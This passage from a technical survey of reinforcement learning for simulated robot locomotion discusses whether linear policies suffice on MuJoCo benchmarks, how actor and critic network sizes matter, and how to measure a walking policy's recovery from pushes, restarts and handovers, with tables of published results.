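The fitted weights are more informative. The features included sine waves of time, which would have allowed an open-loop gait, but the largest HalfCheetah weights fell mainly on features of the robot's current state. Swimmer showed a similar pattern. An open-loop gait can earn a similar return on these tasks, but the search found controllers that rely mostly on feedback. However, the size of a weight is only a rough guide to a feature's importance, because the search can spread weight across correlated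 features.

### What linear success proves

Recht, who co-wrote the ARS paper, concluded from the success of linear policies that the MuJoCo tasks are easy, or at least much easier than researchers had believed. He also wrote that a small set of benchmarks encourages overfitting, and suggested that the tasks have more to do with exploiting the simulator's approximations than with learning a reasonable way to walk.

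Recht draws part of his evidence from the history of the tasks. Tassa, Erez and Todorov had used these robots to test a planner that repeatedly simulates a short stretch of the future, takes the first action of its best plan, and plans again. Recht thought the resulting walks looked considerably better than the gaits that popular reinforcement learning methods usually find. If so, the simulator allows more natural gaits, but the reward does not favour them. The Walker2d policy that runs at the speed of a world-class sprinter also suggests that the reward does not favour natural gaits.

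A task can be easy without rewarding unrealistic motion. A small linear controller might produce a natural gait, especially in a body that already tends to walk. A linear policy's success supports the claim that the tasks are easy, but whether policies exploit the simulator has to be judged from their gaits. Recht offers no test that separates real skill from exploitation. One such test would run a policy with a different model of ground contact and measure how much of its speed it keeps.

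Recht proposes the linear quadratic regulator with unknown dynamics as a replacement. Researchers can generate as many instances as they like, and they know the best achievable cost for each one, which nobody knows for HalfCheetah. This makes it a good test of training algorithms. But it cannot show what a neural network adds, because the best policy for this problem is always linear.

A NIPS reviewer of the ARS paper rejected the argument that ARS exposes a weakness in the benchmark. The reviewer wrote that the argument would hold if plain random search came close to the deep methods, but that Mania and colleagues had modified the algorithm to suit particular tasks, and highly customised methods generally do well on the problems they were built for. In the reviewer's view, complex learning methods are valuable because they are general. The reviewer said that work by Choromanski and colleagues,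 which used a simpler and more generic algorithm on the MuJoCo tasks, supported the argument better.

Mania and colleagues used one version of ARS for Swimmer and others for the remaining tasks, chose settings separately for each task, and removed the survival bonus from four of them. Their results are therefore weak evidence that random search would work on an unfamiliar robot without similar adjustments.

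The results are still strong evidence about the policies, because one successful matrix is enough to show that a task has a linear solution. Customisation could undermine this only if it had changed the robot or the final scoring, and Mania and colleagues scored their policies with the default reward. Of the other two reviewers, one thought the results raised serious questions about how researchers evaluate algorithms with MuJoCo, and the other expected the paper to lead researchers to look for harder baselines.

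Rajeswaran and colleagues made a more modest claim, which is the easiest to defend. They said that the benchmark tasks were insufficient to show which architecture is best, and that researchers should not use complex policies by default without comparing them with simpler ones. They did not say that linear policies are the best choice for control. Their claim holds even if the gaits are realistic and the training was heavily tuned, because a task on which a linear policy and a neural network score about the same cannot show which is better.

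Whether linear policies still score close to neural networks depends on the task. On HalfCheetah, networks now score far higher than any known linear policy. But the networks were also trained with different algorithms, so their lead does not show how much of the improvement comes from the policy's architecture.

### Where deep methods pull ahead

Mania and colleagues published the clearest early example of this gap, a comparison on HalfCheetah. In ten million steps, SAC reached about 11,500 and ARS reached 5,024. Soft Q-learning, a relative of SAC, reached about 8,000, and DDPG reached about 6,500. HalfCheetah has no survival bonus, so these differences reflect speed and effort.

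Before the bonus is subtracted, SAC has a large advantage only on HalfCheetah. On Ant, ARS reached 2,072 after ten million steps and SAC about 2,500. ARS scored higher on Hopper, with 3,306 to SAC's roughly 3,000 after two million steps, and on Walker2d, with 4,205 to about 3,500 after five million.

More recent research has moved to tasks that are also hard for ordinary deep methods. Many come from the DeepMind Control Suite, another set of tasks simulated in MuJoCo. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) classes all the suite's dog and humanoid tasks as hard. According to *Generative Actor-Critic with Soft Bridge Policies* (2026), the dog has 223 observation entries and 38 actions, and the humanoid has 67 and 21. HumanoidBench, a separate benchmark, uses a model of the H1 humanoid robot with 19 powered joints.

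*WIMLE* (2026) compares eight methods on the dog and humanoid tasks, with returns divided by 1,000 so that scores run from 0 to 1. The table shows six of the methods after one million steps. Each score is an interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results.

| Method | Approach | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | Trains its policy inside a learned model | 0.010 |
| SAC | Standard networks | 0.069 |
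| TD-MPC2 | Plans with a learned model | 0.527 |
| SimBa | Larger networks with normalisation and shortcut connections | 0.773 |
| BRO | Larger networks with normalisation and shortcut connections | 0.864 |
| WIMLE | Learned model that tracks its own uncertainty | 0.897 |

SAC uses a neural network and does well on HalfCheetah, yet it scores low on the dog tasks, having learned almost nothing after a million steps. If a linear policy also failed on the dog tasks after the same training, that alone would not show that no linear policy can control the dog.

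Since then, *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) has reported the best results on the four dog tasks, clear gains on humanoid walking and running, and scores at or near the best on HumanoidBench. Its policy divides each action dimension into discrete choices, and a planner then refines the candidate actions over several rounds. These controllers do far more computation per action than one matrix multiplication.

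### Large critics and small actors

The improvement from SAC to SimBa appears to come mainly from the networks. But SAC-type methods use the critic only during training, and the finished robot needs only the actor, which is the policy. So a method that requires large networks for training might still produce a policy that a small network could represent.

A task's best policy can be simpler than its value function. In the linear quadratic regulator, for example, the best policy is linear in the state, but the value of an action is quadratic in the state and action together. For a problem with HalfCheetah's 17 observation entries and 6 actions, the policy would need 102 weights and the value function 276. Rajeswaran and colleagues suggested testing whether quadratic value functions might be enough for most benchmark tasks, since good linear policies exist for them.

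In most experiments that vary the sizes of the actor and critic separately, enlarging the critic helps more. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* (2025) trains one agent on ten robot-arm tasks. With a critic 1,024 units wide, shrinking the actor made little difference. With an actor of that width, shrinking the critic to 400 or 200 units substantially reduced performance.

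Ma, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Dynamic Sparse Training for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied the dog and humanoid running tasks. Besides an actor and a critic, their agent has an encoder, which learns to turn observations into internal features by predicting what happens next. They enlarged one of these three parts at a time, making it three and five times wider and deeper. Enlarged critics had the worst training problems, including a gradual loss of the ability to learn from new data. The enlarged actor worked best when they randomly removed 60 percent of its weights before training and never restored them. Enlarging the original agent to 362 million parameters without changing its design made training fail completely, so size alone does not explain the success of recent methods.

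*RN-D* (2026) kept the critic fixed and varied the actor's width from 64 to 512 units on the Gym Humanoid task. Wider actors learned faster, especially up to 128 or 256 units, but the widest sometimes had slightly lower final scores.

There are exceptions. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) varied the depth of the actor and critic networks on three goal-reaching tasks. The critic's depth mattered more for a humanoid and a robot arm, but the actor's mattered more for an ant in a large maze. Choosing a route through a maze plausibly requires a more complex policy than repeating a gait.

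Shrinking the actor can still lower returns. In *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) reduced SAC's actor from two layers of 256 units to two layers of 128, 32 or 8, and left the critic unchanged. Returns fell on every DeepMind Control task they tested. The smallest actor had about 1 percent of the original weights. For a robot like HalfCheetah, it would use 270 parameters to compute its mean action, compared with 108 for a linear policy.

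Much of the performance lost by shrinking the actor came from poor exploration, rather than from the small network's inability to represent a good policy. Mastikhina and colleagues trained a full-sized actor on data collected by a small one. Its performance also fell, and it fell further when the data came from a smaller actor. Training the smallest actor on data from a full-sized one generally improved its performance on the tasks where it had lost most.

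This happened partly because SAC trains two critics and uses the lower of their value estimates to avoid overvaluing actions. With a small actor, the estimates became too low and the actor tried a narrower range of actions. Using the average or the higher estimate instead recovered much of the lost return, and on one hopping task the small actor sometimes beat the ordinary full-sized agent. Several standard ways of regularising the critic raised its estimates but did little to improve the return.

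This result is weaker with pixel input. When the agent received images instead of joint angles and velocities, smaller actors again did worse, but data from a full-sized actor did not help much, and changing how the critics were combined helped less. For images, Mastikhina and colleagues also removed layers from the part of the actor that processes them. Some of those small actors may have been unable to extract the robot's state, which would be a limit of the policy itself.

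None of these experiments tests a linear policy on the dog. The matrix would have 8,474 weights, only a third more than the one ARS trained for the old Humanoid, so its size is no reason to rule out random search. For the DeepMind humanoid, the matrix would have just 1,407 weights. Another approach would be to fit a matrix to the actions of a trained dog policy, then let the matrix control the dog and measure how far it runs. Success would show that a linear solution exists, but failure wouldn't rule one out, because a different matrix might still produce a different gait that works.

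## How to test a policy away from its training trajectory

To find out whether a walking policy survives a push, a tester has to push the robot many times and count how often it goes back to walking. The result depends on when in the stride the push comes, how long the robot has to recover and what counts as recovery, so the tester should decide all three before the first trial.

### The procedure

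The steps below assume that the tester has a trained policy, its saved normalisation statistics and full control of the simulator.

1. Define the intended motion in numbers. Run the policy undisturbed and record its average speed per stride and the usual range of its torso height and tilt. The robot has recovered when all three are back in range and stay there.
2. Choose the perturbation: its size, direction and duration, and the body part it acts on. Include a push so weak that the robot should always recover and one so strong that it rarely does.
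3. Check that recovery is physically possible by finding some controller, not necessarily the one under test, that recovers from the same state.
4. Switch off the termination condition, so that the rollout continues after a bad lean. Gymnasium has an option for this, `terminate_when_unhealthy`. Record separately when the robot crosses the old limit.
5. Freeze the observation normalisation at its values from the end of training.
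6. Apply the perturbation at varied phases of the gait, once the robot has reached its steady motion.
7. Count the recoveries within a fixed time, out of all the trials started. Run some trials without a perturbation for comparison.

It is easy to forget to freeze the normalisation statistics during testing, and if they keep updating, later trials test a different policy from the first. Suppose a velocity reading had a standard deviation of 0.2 during training. A push that raises the reading by 2 then raises the policy's normalised input by 10. If the standard deviation grows to 0.5 over a long series of pushes, the same push raises the input by only 4, and a linear policy corrects it less than half as strongly.

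*P-BFM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually complete protocol of this kind for a simulated humanoid that follows recorded human motions. Each rollout lasts 10 seconds, and a horizontal force of 50 to 200 N acts on the pelvis from 2.0 to 2.2 seconds. The humanoid has to bring its heading to within 30 degrees of the recorded motion and its horizontal velocity to within 0.5 m/s no later than 5 seconds after the push, then stay within both limits until the rollout ends. Falls don't reset the simulation, and every scheduled trial counts in the denominator, including those that broke off early.

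The measured recovery rate depends on the deadline. On one set of motions, Wang and colleagues' own controller recovered within 5 seconds in 70 percent of trials, but within 3 seconds in only 57 percent. The criterion covers only heading and velocity, so a robot could meet it without standing upright. Wang and colleagues warn against treating the result as a general rate of recovery from falls.

### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

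Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, classified test states by how a policy could come to be in them. On-policy states are those that the policy meets, with more than some tiny probability, when it runs from a normal start. Off-policy states are the ones that it doesn't meet but that some other policy could reach from the same start. Unreachable states are valid states of the task that no policy can reach from that start:

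$$S_{\text{off}} = S_{\text{reachable}} \setminus S_{\text{on}}, \qquad S_{\text{unreachable}} = S \setminus S_{\text{reachable}}$$

Witty and colleagues call good performance in on-policy states repetition, which is what an ordinary benchmark score measures. They call good performance in off-policy states interpolation, and in unreachable states extrapolation. In their simplest example, a player on a grid has to move one column to the right at every step, either straight or diagonally. The player therefore can't reach the corner above its starting cell, but could still get to the goal if placed there.

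In locomotion, the termination condition affects whether a policy can reach a given off-trajectory state. In the default Hopper task, no policy can reach a 30-degree lean, because the episode ends at about 11 degrees. With termination switched off, any forward fall passes through that lean.

Witty and colleagues tested deep Q-network policies on Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player earns points by covering the segments of a grid while avoiding five enemies. The networks estimate the future reward of each move from the screen image and choose the move with the highest estimate.

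The tests of off-policy states started from points between 100 and 900 steps into a game. In some trials, the policy reached that point itself and then took 10 or 20 random actions. In others, it took over from a human player or from a different trained network. The tests of unreachable states used a purpose-built copy of the game with an editable internal state. The edits removed one to four enemies, moved one enemy along its path, added a segment to the grid, filled in up to four segments in advance, or started the player in a random place.

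The fully trained network performed poorly after small edits, especially filled segments and random starting places, where the player mostly stood still. In one example, filling a single segment cut the reward by a factor of ten, even though it left the player less to do. The network also overestimated its future reward in off-policy and unreachable states, and the conditions with the largest overestimates had the lowest rewards.

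Starting each training episode with 50 random actions helped most, nearly doubling the reward from human starts and in all the edited games. Some smaller networks also did better than the standard one. Training until the score stopped improving made performance in unfamiliar states slightly worse.

These results come from one deterministic game with a fixed starting position, where a policy can score well by memorising a single route. The MuJoCo tasks at least vary the starting state slightly.

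A policy may have visited an off-policy state during training, when it acted with noise and went through many worse versions of itself. Witty and colleagues point out that an evaluator without the training records can't rule this out, whereas an unreachable state is certain to be new. Editing the state also lets the tester change one thing at a time. After a handover from another policy, a walker's speed, posture and stride may all be unfamiliar, and if it falls, the tester can't tell which of them was the cause.

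### Four ways to reach an off-trajectory state

| Method | What the tester does | What a recovery shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed start | Sets positions and velocities directly | The policy can handle that pose or heading | The pose may never occur in use, or may be impossible |
| Timed push | Applies a force during the gait | The policy can absorb a disturbance while moving | The result depends on phase, direction and duration |
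| Random actions | Replaces the policy's actions for a short time | The policy can correct errors that its own motors can cause | Short bursts barely move the robot off its path |
| Handover | Starts from the middle of another policy's rollout | The policy can take over from a different working gait | It covers only states that other policies visit |

Changing the starting state is useful for testing how a policy responds to a single quantity, such as heading. Rajeswaran and colleagues turned the swimmer's heading by up to 90 degrees to either side and measured how far it then swam. They instead pushed the walker and the hopper along the direction of travel for 0.5 seconds.

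You can apply random actions without access to the simulator's internal state, but the number of steps means little unless you also know how long each one lasts. Ten steps take 0.5 seconds on HalfCheetah and 0.08 seconds on Walker2d. Torques drawn independently at each step tend to cancel out, so holding one random torque for all the steps usually moves the robot further.

*Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an Atari study from 2015, had already used two similar methods. In its "null op starts", the agent did nothing for a random number of frames before play began. In its "human starts", the agent took over from a human professional's play at one of 100 starting points per game, and only the score earned after the takeover counted. A locomotion test should likewise leave out the distance and reward from before the handover.

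Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, turned the handover into a systematic test for MuJoCo robots. They trained ten policies with each algorithm and ran 200 rollouts per policy. They kept the 100 rollouts with the highest returns and drew five states from each rollout. Another policy then took over from each state and passed if it avoided termination for a set number of steps. A robot that stops and stands still would pass this test, so the tester also has to check its speed to find out whether it resumes its gait.

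### A worked example: from newtons to a recovery rate

A force in newtons says little about a push unless the reader also knows its duration and the robot's mass. A constant force $F$ acting for a time $t$ delivers an impulse $J = Ft$. If no other force acts, the velocity of a robot of mass $m$ changes by

$$\Delta v = \frac{Ft}{m}$$

A 40 N push lasting 0.5 seconds delivers an impulse of 20 newton-seconds, which changes the velocity of a 20 kg walker by 1 m/s and that of a 10 kg robot by 2 m/s. The mass of a MuJoCo robot is the sum of the body masses in its model.

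However, other forces also act during the push. In half a second, a walker may complete a whole step, and its feet push against the ground as the policy responds. The calculated 1 m/s therefore measures how hard the push is but doesn't predict the walker's speed afterwards. A force of 400 N for 0.05 seconds has the same impulse but leaves the policy almost no time to respond during the push, so the actual change in velocity is closer to the calculated value. For comparison, *Learning a Control Policy for Fall Prevention on an Assistive Walking Device* (Kumar, Ha and colleagues, 2019) reports that 800 N for 0.05 seconds changes the velocity of its simulated human by roughly 0.5 m/s, which implies a mass of about 80 kg.

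*Understanding the Stability of Deep Control Policies for Biped Locomotion* (2020) applies pushes at the shoulder and normalises them by body weight, giving them in newton-seconds per kilogram, which is the same unit as metres per second. Wang and colleagues push at the pelvis. A push well above the centre of mass also tips the body, so two pushes with the same $\Delta v$ can differ in difficulty.

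Now suppose the tester pushes the walker at 100 randomly chosen moments, and it recovers within 5 seconds in 62 of them. The estimated recovery rate is $\hat p = 0.62$. With $n = 100$ and $z = 1.96$, the Wilson formula gives a 95 percent interval of

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}} = 0.616 \pm 0.093$$

or 52 to 71 percent. The result to report is "62 recoveries in 100 trials (95 percent interval 52 to 71 percent), push of 1 m/s from behind, 5-second limit".

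If another policy recovers 70 times in 100, the difference between the two is 8 points, with an interval from about −5 to 21, so 100 trials each are too few to tell which policy is better. Narrowing the interval for one policy's recovery rate to about 5 points either side takes about 360 trials.

The formula also assumes independent trials. If the simulation and policy are both deterministic, repeating the same push from the same state gives the same outcome, so a hundred repetitions provide no more information than one. The push's timing, its direction or the starting state has to vary between trials.

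Even then, the interval applies to one trained policy, not to the training method. *Learning Emergent Gaits with Decentralized Phase Oscillators* (2024), a study of a walking robot, reports the mean and standard deviation of the failure rate across ten policies for each training setup.

Testing a single push size can miss the difference between two policies if both always recover or both always fail, so researchers often look for the largest push each policy can survive. *Sim-to-Real Learning for Bipedal Locomotion Under Unsensed Dynamic Loads* (2022) uses a line search to find this limit in each direction for a two-legged robot. Each force acts for 0.2 seconds, and the robot passes if it is still up 3 seconds later. The search takes few trials, but it assumes that a robot that survives one force also survives every smaller one, which may not be true in the middle of a stride.

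*ADP* (2026) raises the change of velocity in steps of 0.5 m/s and reports the largest impulse at which the success rate, averaged over four directions, stays above 80 percent. This average can hide a low success rate in one direction. *LocoWM* (2026) avoids this by mapping the success rate for every combination of direction and force and marking where half the trials succeed. Its robots withstood sideways pushes best, while those in *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) did better against pushes along the direction of walking.

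### How a test can mislead

Early termination can hide a recovery. A hopper that leans 15 degrees after a push might still straighten up, but the default task ends the episode before it can, so the tester counts a fall. The time limit can also hide the outcome of a push. A push at step 950 of a Walker2d rollout leaves 0.4 seconds before the end, which may be too short for the walker to either fall or recover.

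HalfCheetah has the opposite problem. It has no termination condition, so it records no falls, and Lan and colleagues left it out of their tests for this reason. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) instead defined a fall as the cheetah's pitch exceeding 1.57 radians (90 degrees) or its torso height leaving a set range. They never counted reaching the time limit as a fall.

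Test states that are physically impossible or unrecoverable make a policy look worse than it is. MuJoCo will compute a next state for almost any set of numbers, including one that puts a foot below the floor, and the contact forces may then throw the robot into the air. Other states are physically valid but unrecoverable. For example, no controller can lift the pendulum with a weak motor directly from a large lean. If a tenth of the test states are unrecoverable, a perfect policy scores 90 percent.

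Lan and colleagues tested policies only from "controllable" states. A state is controllable if it lies on a rollout with a high return and enough steps remain after it for the test. The rest of that rollout shows that a policy can continue from that state. They also measured how often the original policies failed from their own states, and the average was below 4 percent in every case. A failure rate well above that is therefore due to the policy that took over.

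A push usually comes without such a demonstration, so the tester has to look for one. Witty and colleagues had the same problem with their edited games, because a low score might mean that the edit had made the game harder. They trained a separate network on each edited version. In four of the five versions, the separately trained network reached 74 to 94 percent of the standard network's score in the ordinary game, so a much better policy existed. In the version with fewer enemies, it reached only 14 percent. Removing enemies should make the game easier, so that training run probably failed, and its score can't be used to judge what is possible.

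A walker's state is recoverable if any controller can recover from it, so a state may still be recoverable after ten controllers have failed. Reporting such unresolved states separately is safer than dropping them.

Average return can be high even when a policy falls in every trial. Suppose a walker earns 4 points per step, and a push at step 800 always makes it fall at step 850. If episodes end when it falls, its average return is 3,400, or 85 percent of the undisturbed 4,000. Distance, which Rajeswaran and colleagues used in their push tests, has a similar weakness. A robot that runs at 4 m/s and falls after 5 seconds covers 20 metres, while one that walks at 1.5 m/s, takes the same push and keeps going for the full 10 seconds covers only 15. Return and distance are useful alongside a count of recoveries but can't replace it.

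Pushing a policy at only one phase of the gait can overstate or understate its robustness. Kumar and colleagues pushed their simulated human at four moments while the left leg was swinging forward, and measured the range of pushes, in size and direction, after which it returned to a steady gait. This range was largest 30 percent of the way through the swing and smallest at 90 percent, a difference of about 28 percent. They suggest that a push just before the heel lands leaves too little time to move the foot.

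A tester can create this problem by accident, because Hopper and Walker2d start almost identically every time and a push at step 250 of every rollout may hit nearly the same phase of the stride. Drawing the push time at random from a window of several strides avoids this. *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* randomises its pushes to prevent a bias towards particular postures, and *Learning Emergent Gaits with Decentralized Phase Oscillators* staggers them so that they land with different numbers of feet on the ground.

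A controller may also have a low recovery rate because it was already failing before the push. Wang and colleagues recorded whether each robot stayed within limits for heading and velocity during the second before the push. One comparison controller broke these limits in 99 percent of trials and had a recovery rate of 1 percent. It could not follow the motions even when undisturbed, so its recovery rate does not show how well it handles pushes. Trials without a push can identify such controllers.

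### Testing from the states where a controller takes over

Recovery controllers need a slightly different test because they take control when another policy is already failing. In SafeExplorer, a training method for robots learning to run, a separate recovery policy takes over whenever the robot's height and tilt leave a safe region, and hands back control once it has steadied the robot. Daneshmand and colleagues trained the recovery policies from random restarts, with joint angles drawn from wide ranges and the body at varied heights and tilts.

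These designer-chosen restarts differ from the states in which the recovery policy has to take over. For example, the ant always started training face up, but it can also end up face down while learning. Daneshmand and colleagues therefore logged every state in which a learning robot left the safe region and ran the recovery policy from each. They did this for robots trained with the full method and for robots trained without its imitation of successful recoveries.

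| Robot | Survived, full method | Survived, reduced version |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Ant | 91.3% | 70.4% |
| Go1 (a four-legged robot) | 97.0% | 97.4% |

On Ant, the same recovery policy survived 91 percent of takeovers from one learner and 70 percent from the other. The difference comes from the states where it took over, so a recovery rate depends on the policy being replaced as well as the recovery policy. Each figure is based on at least 16,000 takeovers, so sampling error is at most half a point. But each figure comes from a single training run, and another seed might give a different one.

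Many of these takeovers are easy, because the safe region is set conservatively and some robots would have stayed up without help. For a harder test, Daneshmand and colleagues measured a catch rate on Walker2d. They let an unassisted walker run and saved 200 states in which it had just crossed the chosen limit. In 88 to 97 percent of these states, the walker fell within about 15 to 20 steps if left uncontrolled. The catch rate is the share of such states from which a recovery policy returns the walker to the safe region before it falls. It is stricter than the survival rates in the table, and the two are not comparable.

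They then trained new walkers with recovery policies of different quality, ten seeds each, and counted the falls during training.

| Recovery policy | Catch rate | Falls during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37,954 |
| Best | 97% | 9,634 |
| Middle | 72% | 120,080 |
| Weakest | 58% | 115,608 |

Walkers trained with a recovery policy that caught 72 percent of doomed states learned almost nothing and fell three times as often as walkers trained without a recovery policy. Catch rates measured before this training distinguished the good recovery policy from the two bad ones, but the return each had earned in its own training did not predict the outcome. The experiment tested only three recovery policies on one robot, so it doesn't show how high the catch rate must be for a recovery policy to help.

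A recovery policy can catch nearly all the test states and still prevent few falls. In an earlier set-up, the best recovery policy caught 96 to 99 percent of the test states, yet the walkers fell almost as often as without it. Across the runs with that set-up, 61 percent of the falls happened in episodes where the recovery policy never took over. It was called only when the walker's distance from upright, a single measure combining height and tilt, crossed a limit. A walker whose body simply sank to the ground never crossed it. The test states all came from moments when the walker had crossed the limit, so they could not include falls of this kind. Comparing the test states with a log of real falls would have shown that these falls were missing.

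## What push and restart tests have found in simulated locomotion

### Turned swimmers and pushed walkers

In their 2017 tests, Rajeswaran and colleagues turned swimmers by up to 90 degrees to either side and pushed walkers and hoppers along their direction of travel for half a second. They did not apply these disturbances during training. They started all the robots from the same positions and velocities and measured how far each travelled.

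They compared three training set-ups:

- Episodes ended when the robot fell, as in the standard tasks.
- Episodes continued after a fall but still started from a narrow range of states.
- Episodes continued after a fall and started from a wide range of states. Some walkers, for example, started lying on the ground.

The swimmer has no termination condition, so it had only the last two set-ups.

Diverse starts gave the best results. Switching off termination gives a policy some experience of lying on the ground, but it did not work as well. The RBF policies withstood the disturbances better than the linear ones.

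The heading test was more familiar to the swimmers trained with diverse starts, because they had begun training episodes facing random directions and had earned a small reward for turning the right way. Their result shows that a swimmer can learn to turn if it practises turning. The pushes are a better test of how policies handle unfamiliar disturbances, because no walker or hopper had been pushed during training, although those with diverse starts had practised getting up.

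The evidence is limited to plots of distance for three robots and a video of falls and recoveries. The paper doesn't report how hard the pushes were or how often each policy recovered. Rajeswaran and colleagues also changed the masses and motor strengths of some robots for these tasks, so the distances may not apply to the standard versions. They described their interactive pushes as a step towards testing robustness, not as the ultimate test.

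### Wider starts and noisy sensors on a throwing task

Researchers use "generalisation" for several tests. *Breaking Habits* (2025) separates out-of-trajectory generalisation, where the robot follows an unfamiliar path in the same environment, from generalisation to new rewards, observations or dynamics. Two frequently cited studies of continuous control mostly tested the second kind.

In *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018) trained PPO policies on Reacher, in which a two-link robot arm has to touch a target, and Thrower, in which a robot arm has to throw a ball into a box. They limited the number of random seeds that set the starting state and goal during training, then tested each policy on 100 other seeds.

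They also made two changes to the test conditions. One multiplied the starting state by up to 100, and the other added random noise to every observation. The table shows average returns on Thrower, with a noise variance of 0.2. Values closer to zero are better.

| Training seeds | Normal starts | Starts × 20 | Starts × 100 | Noisy observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −101 | −101 | −110 | −115 |
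| 5 | −53 | −54 | −65 | −106 |
| 100 | −50 | −50 | −59 | −94 |

With 100 training seeds, multiplying the starting states by 20 lowered the return by less than one point, and multiplying them by 100 lowered it by about nine. Noisy observations lowered it by 44 points. The policies performed fairly well from unfamiliar starting states but badly with noisy observations. Increasing the number of training seeds from one to five nearly halved the size of the negative return, so a little variety in training helped a great deal.

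The wider starts test off-trajectory states, and the small losses count against a general claim that policies fail away from their training path. But Thrower's arm is fixed to a base, so it can't fall over and lose the rest of its episode as a walker can. An awkward start may spoil part of a throw.

The effect of the multiplier also depends on the width of the original range, so the same multiplier could be harmless on one robot and make another fall immediately. Hopper's starting noise is ±0.005. Multiplying it by 20 would give ±0.1, HalfCheetah's default for positions. Multiplying it by 100 would give ±0.5, which for the torso angle is well past Hopper's tilt limit of 0.2 radians.

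### Noise and changed physics on Walker2d

Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested three of the locomotion robots (Walker2d, Hopper and HalfCheetah) and two pendulum tasks. They trained 12 policies for each setting and ran each policy 20 times per test condition. Training and test episodes drew their starting states from the same distribution.

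The tests varied the observations, the actions and the physics. For Walker2d, they changed the physics by varying the robot's mass, friction, gravity and a horizontal wind. These changed at every time step in one test and once per episode in another. The table shows the average returns of Walker2d policies trained with PPO without any of these disturbances. The numbers at the top are the disturbance strengths.

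| Disturbance | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on observations | 3,724 | 2,522 | 938 |
| Noise on actions | 3,679 | 2,096 | 920 |
| Physics changed every step | 3,756 | 3,134 | 2,529 |
| Physics changed every episode | 3,725 | 3,229 | 2,462 |

At the highest strength, the walkers lost about three-quarters of their return under either kind of noise and about a third under either kind of change in physics. These are large disturbances, since a standard deviation of 0.4 is about 23 degrees on an angle reading, or 40 percent of a motor's maximum torque.

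Action noise is the closest to a push, because torques that the policy did not choose knock the walker off its trajectory. However, the noise continues throughout the episode, so the walker never has an undisturbed period in which to recover. The average return also doesn't show how many walkers fell and how many only slowed down.

Training with noise helped against the same kind of noise. Walkers trained with action noise of 0.2 scored 1,952 when the noise was raised to 0.4, compared with 920 for walkers trained without it, and their undisturbed return was only slightly lower. Training with varied physics did not clearly help Walker2d against changed physics, but it doubled HalfCheetah's average score across the range of changes, from 1,871 to 3,748.

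Zhao and colleagues also reported that, among seven variants of PPO, those with higher training returns usually did worse under disturbance. On HalfCheetah, the correlation was −0.95 for observation noise and −0.84 for action noise. On Hopper, it was only −0.20 and −0.35. With seven data points, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 in magnitude to be statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Only three of the twelve locomotion correlations are that strong, the two for HalfCheetah and one of −0.76 for Walker2d with observation noise.

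One variant had two hidden layers of 16 units instead of 64. This smaller network had a higher average score than the standard one for every combination of locomotion robot and disturbance, although some differences were small compared with the spread between seeds. Adding a linear component to the small network raised Walker2d's score under action noise from 1,182 to 1,677 but lowered HalfCheetah's from 1,099 to 986. The experiments did not include a purely linear policy, but they show no sign that smaller policies are more fragile.

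### Restarts from another policy's gait

The relay tests by Lan and colleagues leave the physics and sensors unchanged. One policy takes over partway through another's successful rollout, starting from states that are mostly off-policy for it but recoverable.

The table shows how often policies failed when they took over from others trained by the same algorithm with different seeds. TD3 (twin delayed DDPG) is an improved version of DDPG. The second column gives the range of failure rates for the original policies across the three algorithms.

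| Task | Original policies | SAC | TD3 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.6–3.9% | 38.0% | 60.5% | 81.6% |
| Walker2d | 0–0.8% | 26.9% | 36.9% | 70.1% |
| Hopper | 0.4–0.9% | 32.6% | 19.8% | 56.5% |
| Ant | 0.6–1.1% | 2.7% | 10.0% | 3.5% |

Most PPO policies for the two-legged and one-legged robots could not continue the gait of a policy trained identically except for the random seed. Results varied widely between policies. SAC's 38 percent on Humanoid has a standard deviation of 34 points, so some policies handled most takeovers while others failed most.

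When a SAC humanoid failed after taking over from another SAC policy, it lasted about 0.9 seconds on average. This estimate comes from its average score of 319 points, which is 58 steps at about 5.5 points per step.

The returns show that the successful walkers did not simply stand still. SAC walkers that stayed up earned 2,834 points on average in the next 500 steps, close to the 2,979 earned by the SAC policies they had replaced. The survival bonus accounts for only 500 of those points.

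Ant was much easier, which Lan and colleagues attribute to its four legs. Its termination condition may also have helped. The condition checks only the height of the torso, so an ant lying on its back could pass.

The relay tests also included PPO variants trained to withstand altered observations. When these variants took over from ordinary PPO policies, they failed less often than ordinary PPO did on Humanoid (63% vs. 82%) and Hopper (37% vs. 57%), but slightly more often on Walker2d (75% vs. 70%). Tolerance of wrong sensor readings is therefore an unreliable sign that a policy can handle a real change of posture.

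These failure rates don't measure how large a push the policies could withstand. The tests cover only neural networks, and a linear policy might do better or worse.

### Large pushes survived without practice

The strongest evidence against the claim that learned policies are generally fragile comes from computer animation. In *DeepMimic*, Peng, Abbeel and colleagues (2018) used PPO to train neural-network policies to copy recorded human motions. Their simulated humanoid is 1.62 metres tall and weighs 45 kg. They pushed its pelvis for 0.2 seconds halfway through a motion cycle, increasing the force by 10 N at a time until it fell. Training had included no pushes.

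The table gives the largest push the humanoid withstood in each direction. The values in brackets are the changes in velocity these impulses would give a 45 kg body if no other forces acted.

| Motion | Forward push | Sideways push |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 240 N (1.1 m/s) | 300 N (1.3 m/s) |
| Run | 720 N (3.2 m/s) | 300 N (1.3 m/s) |
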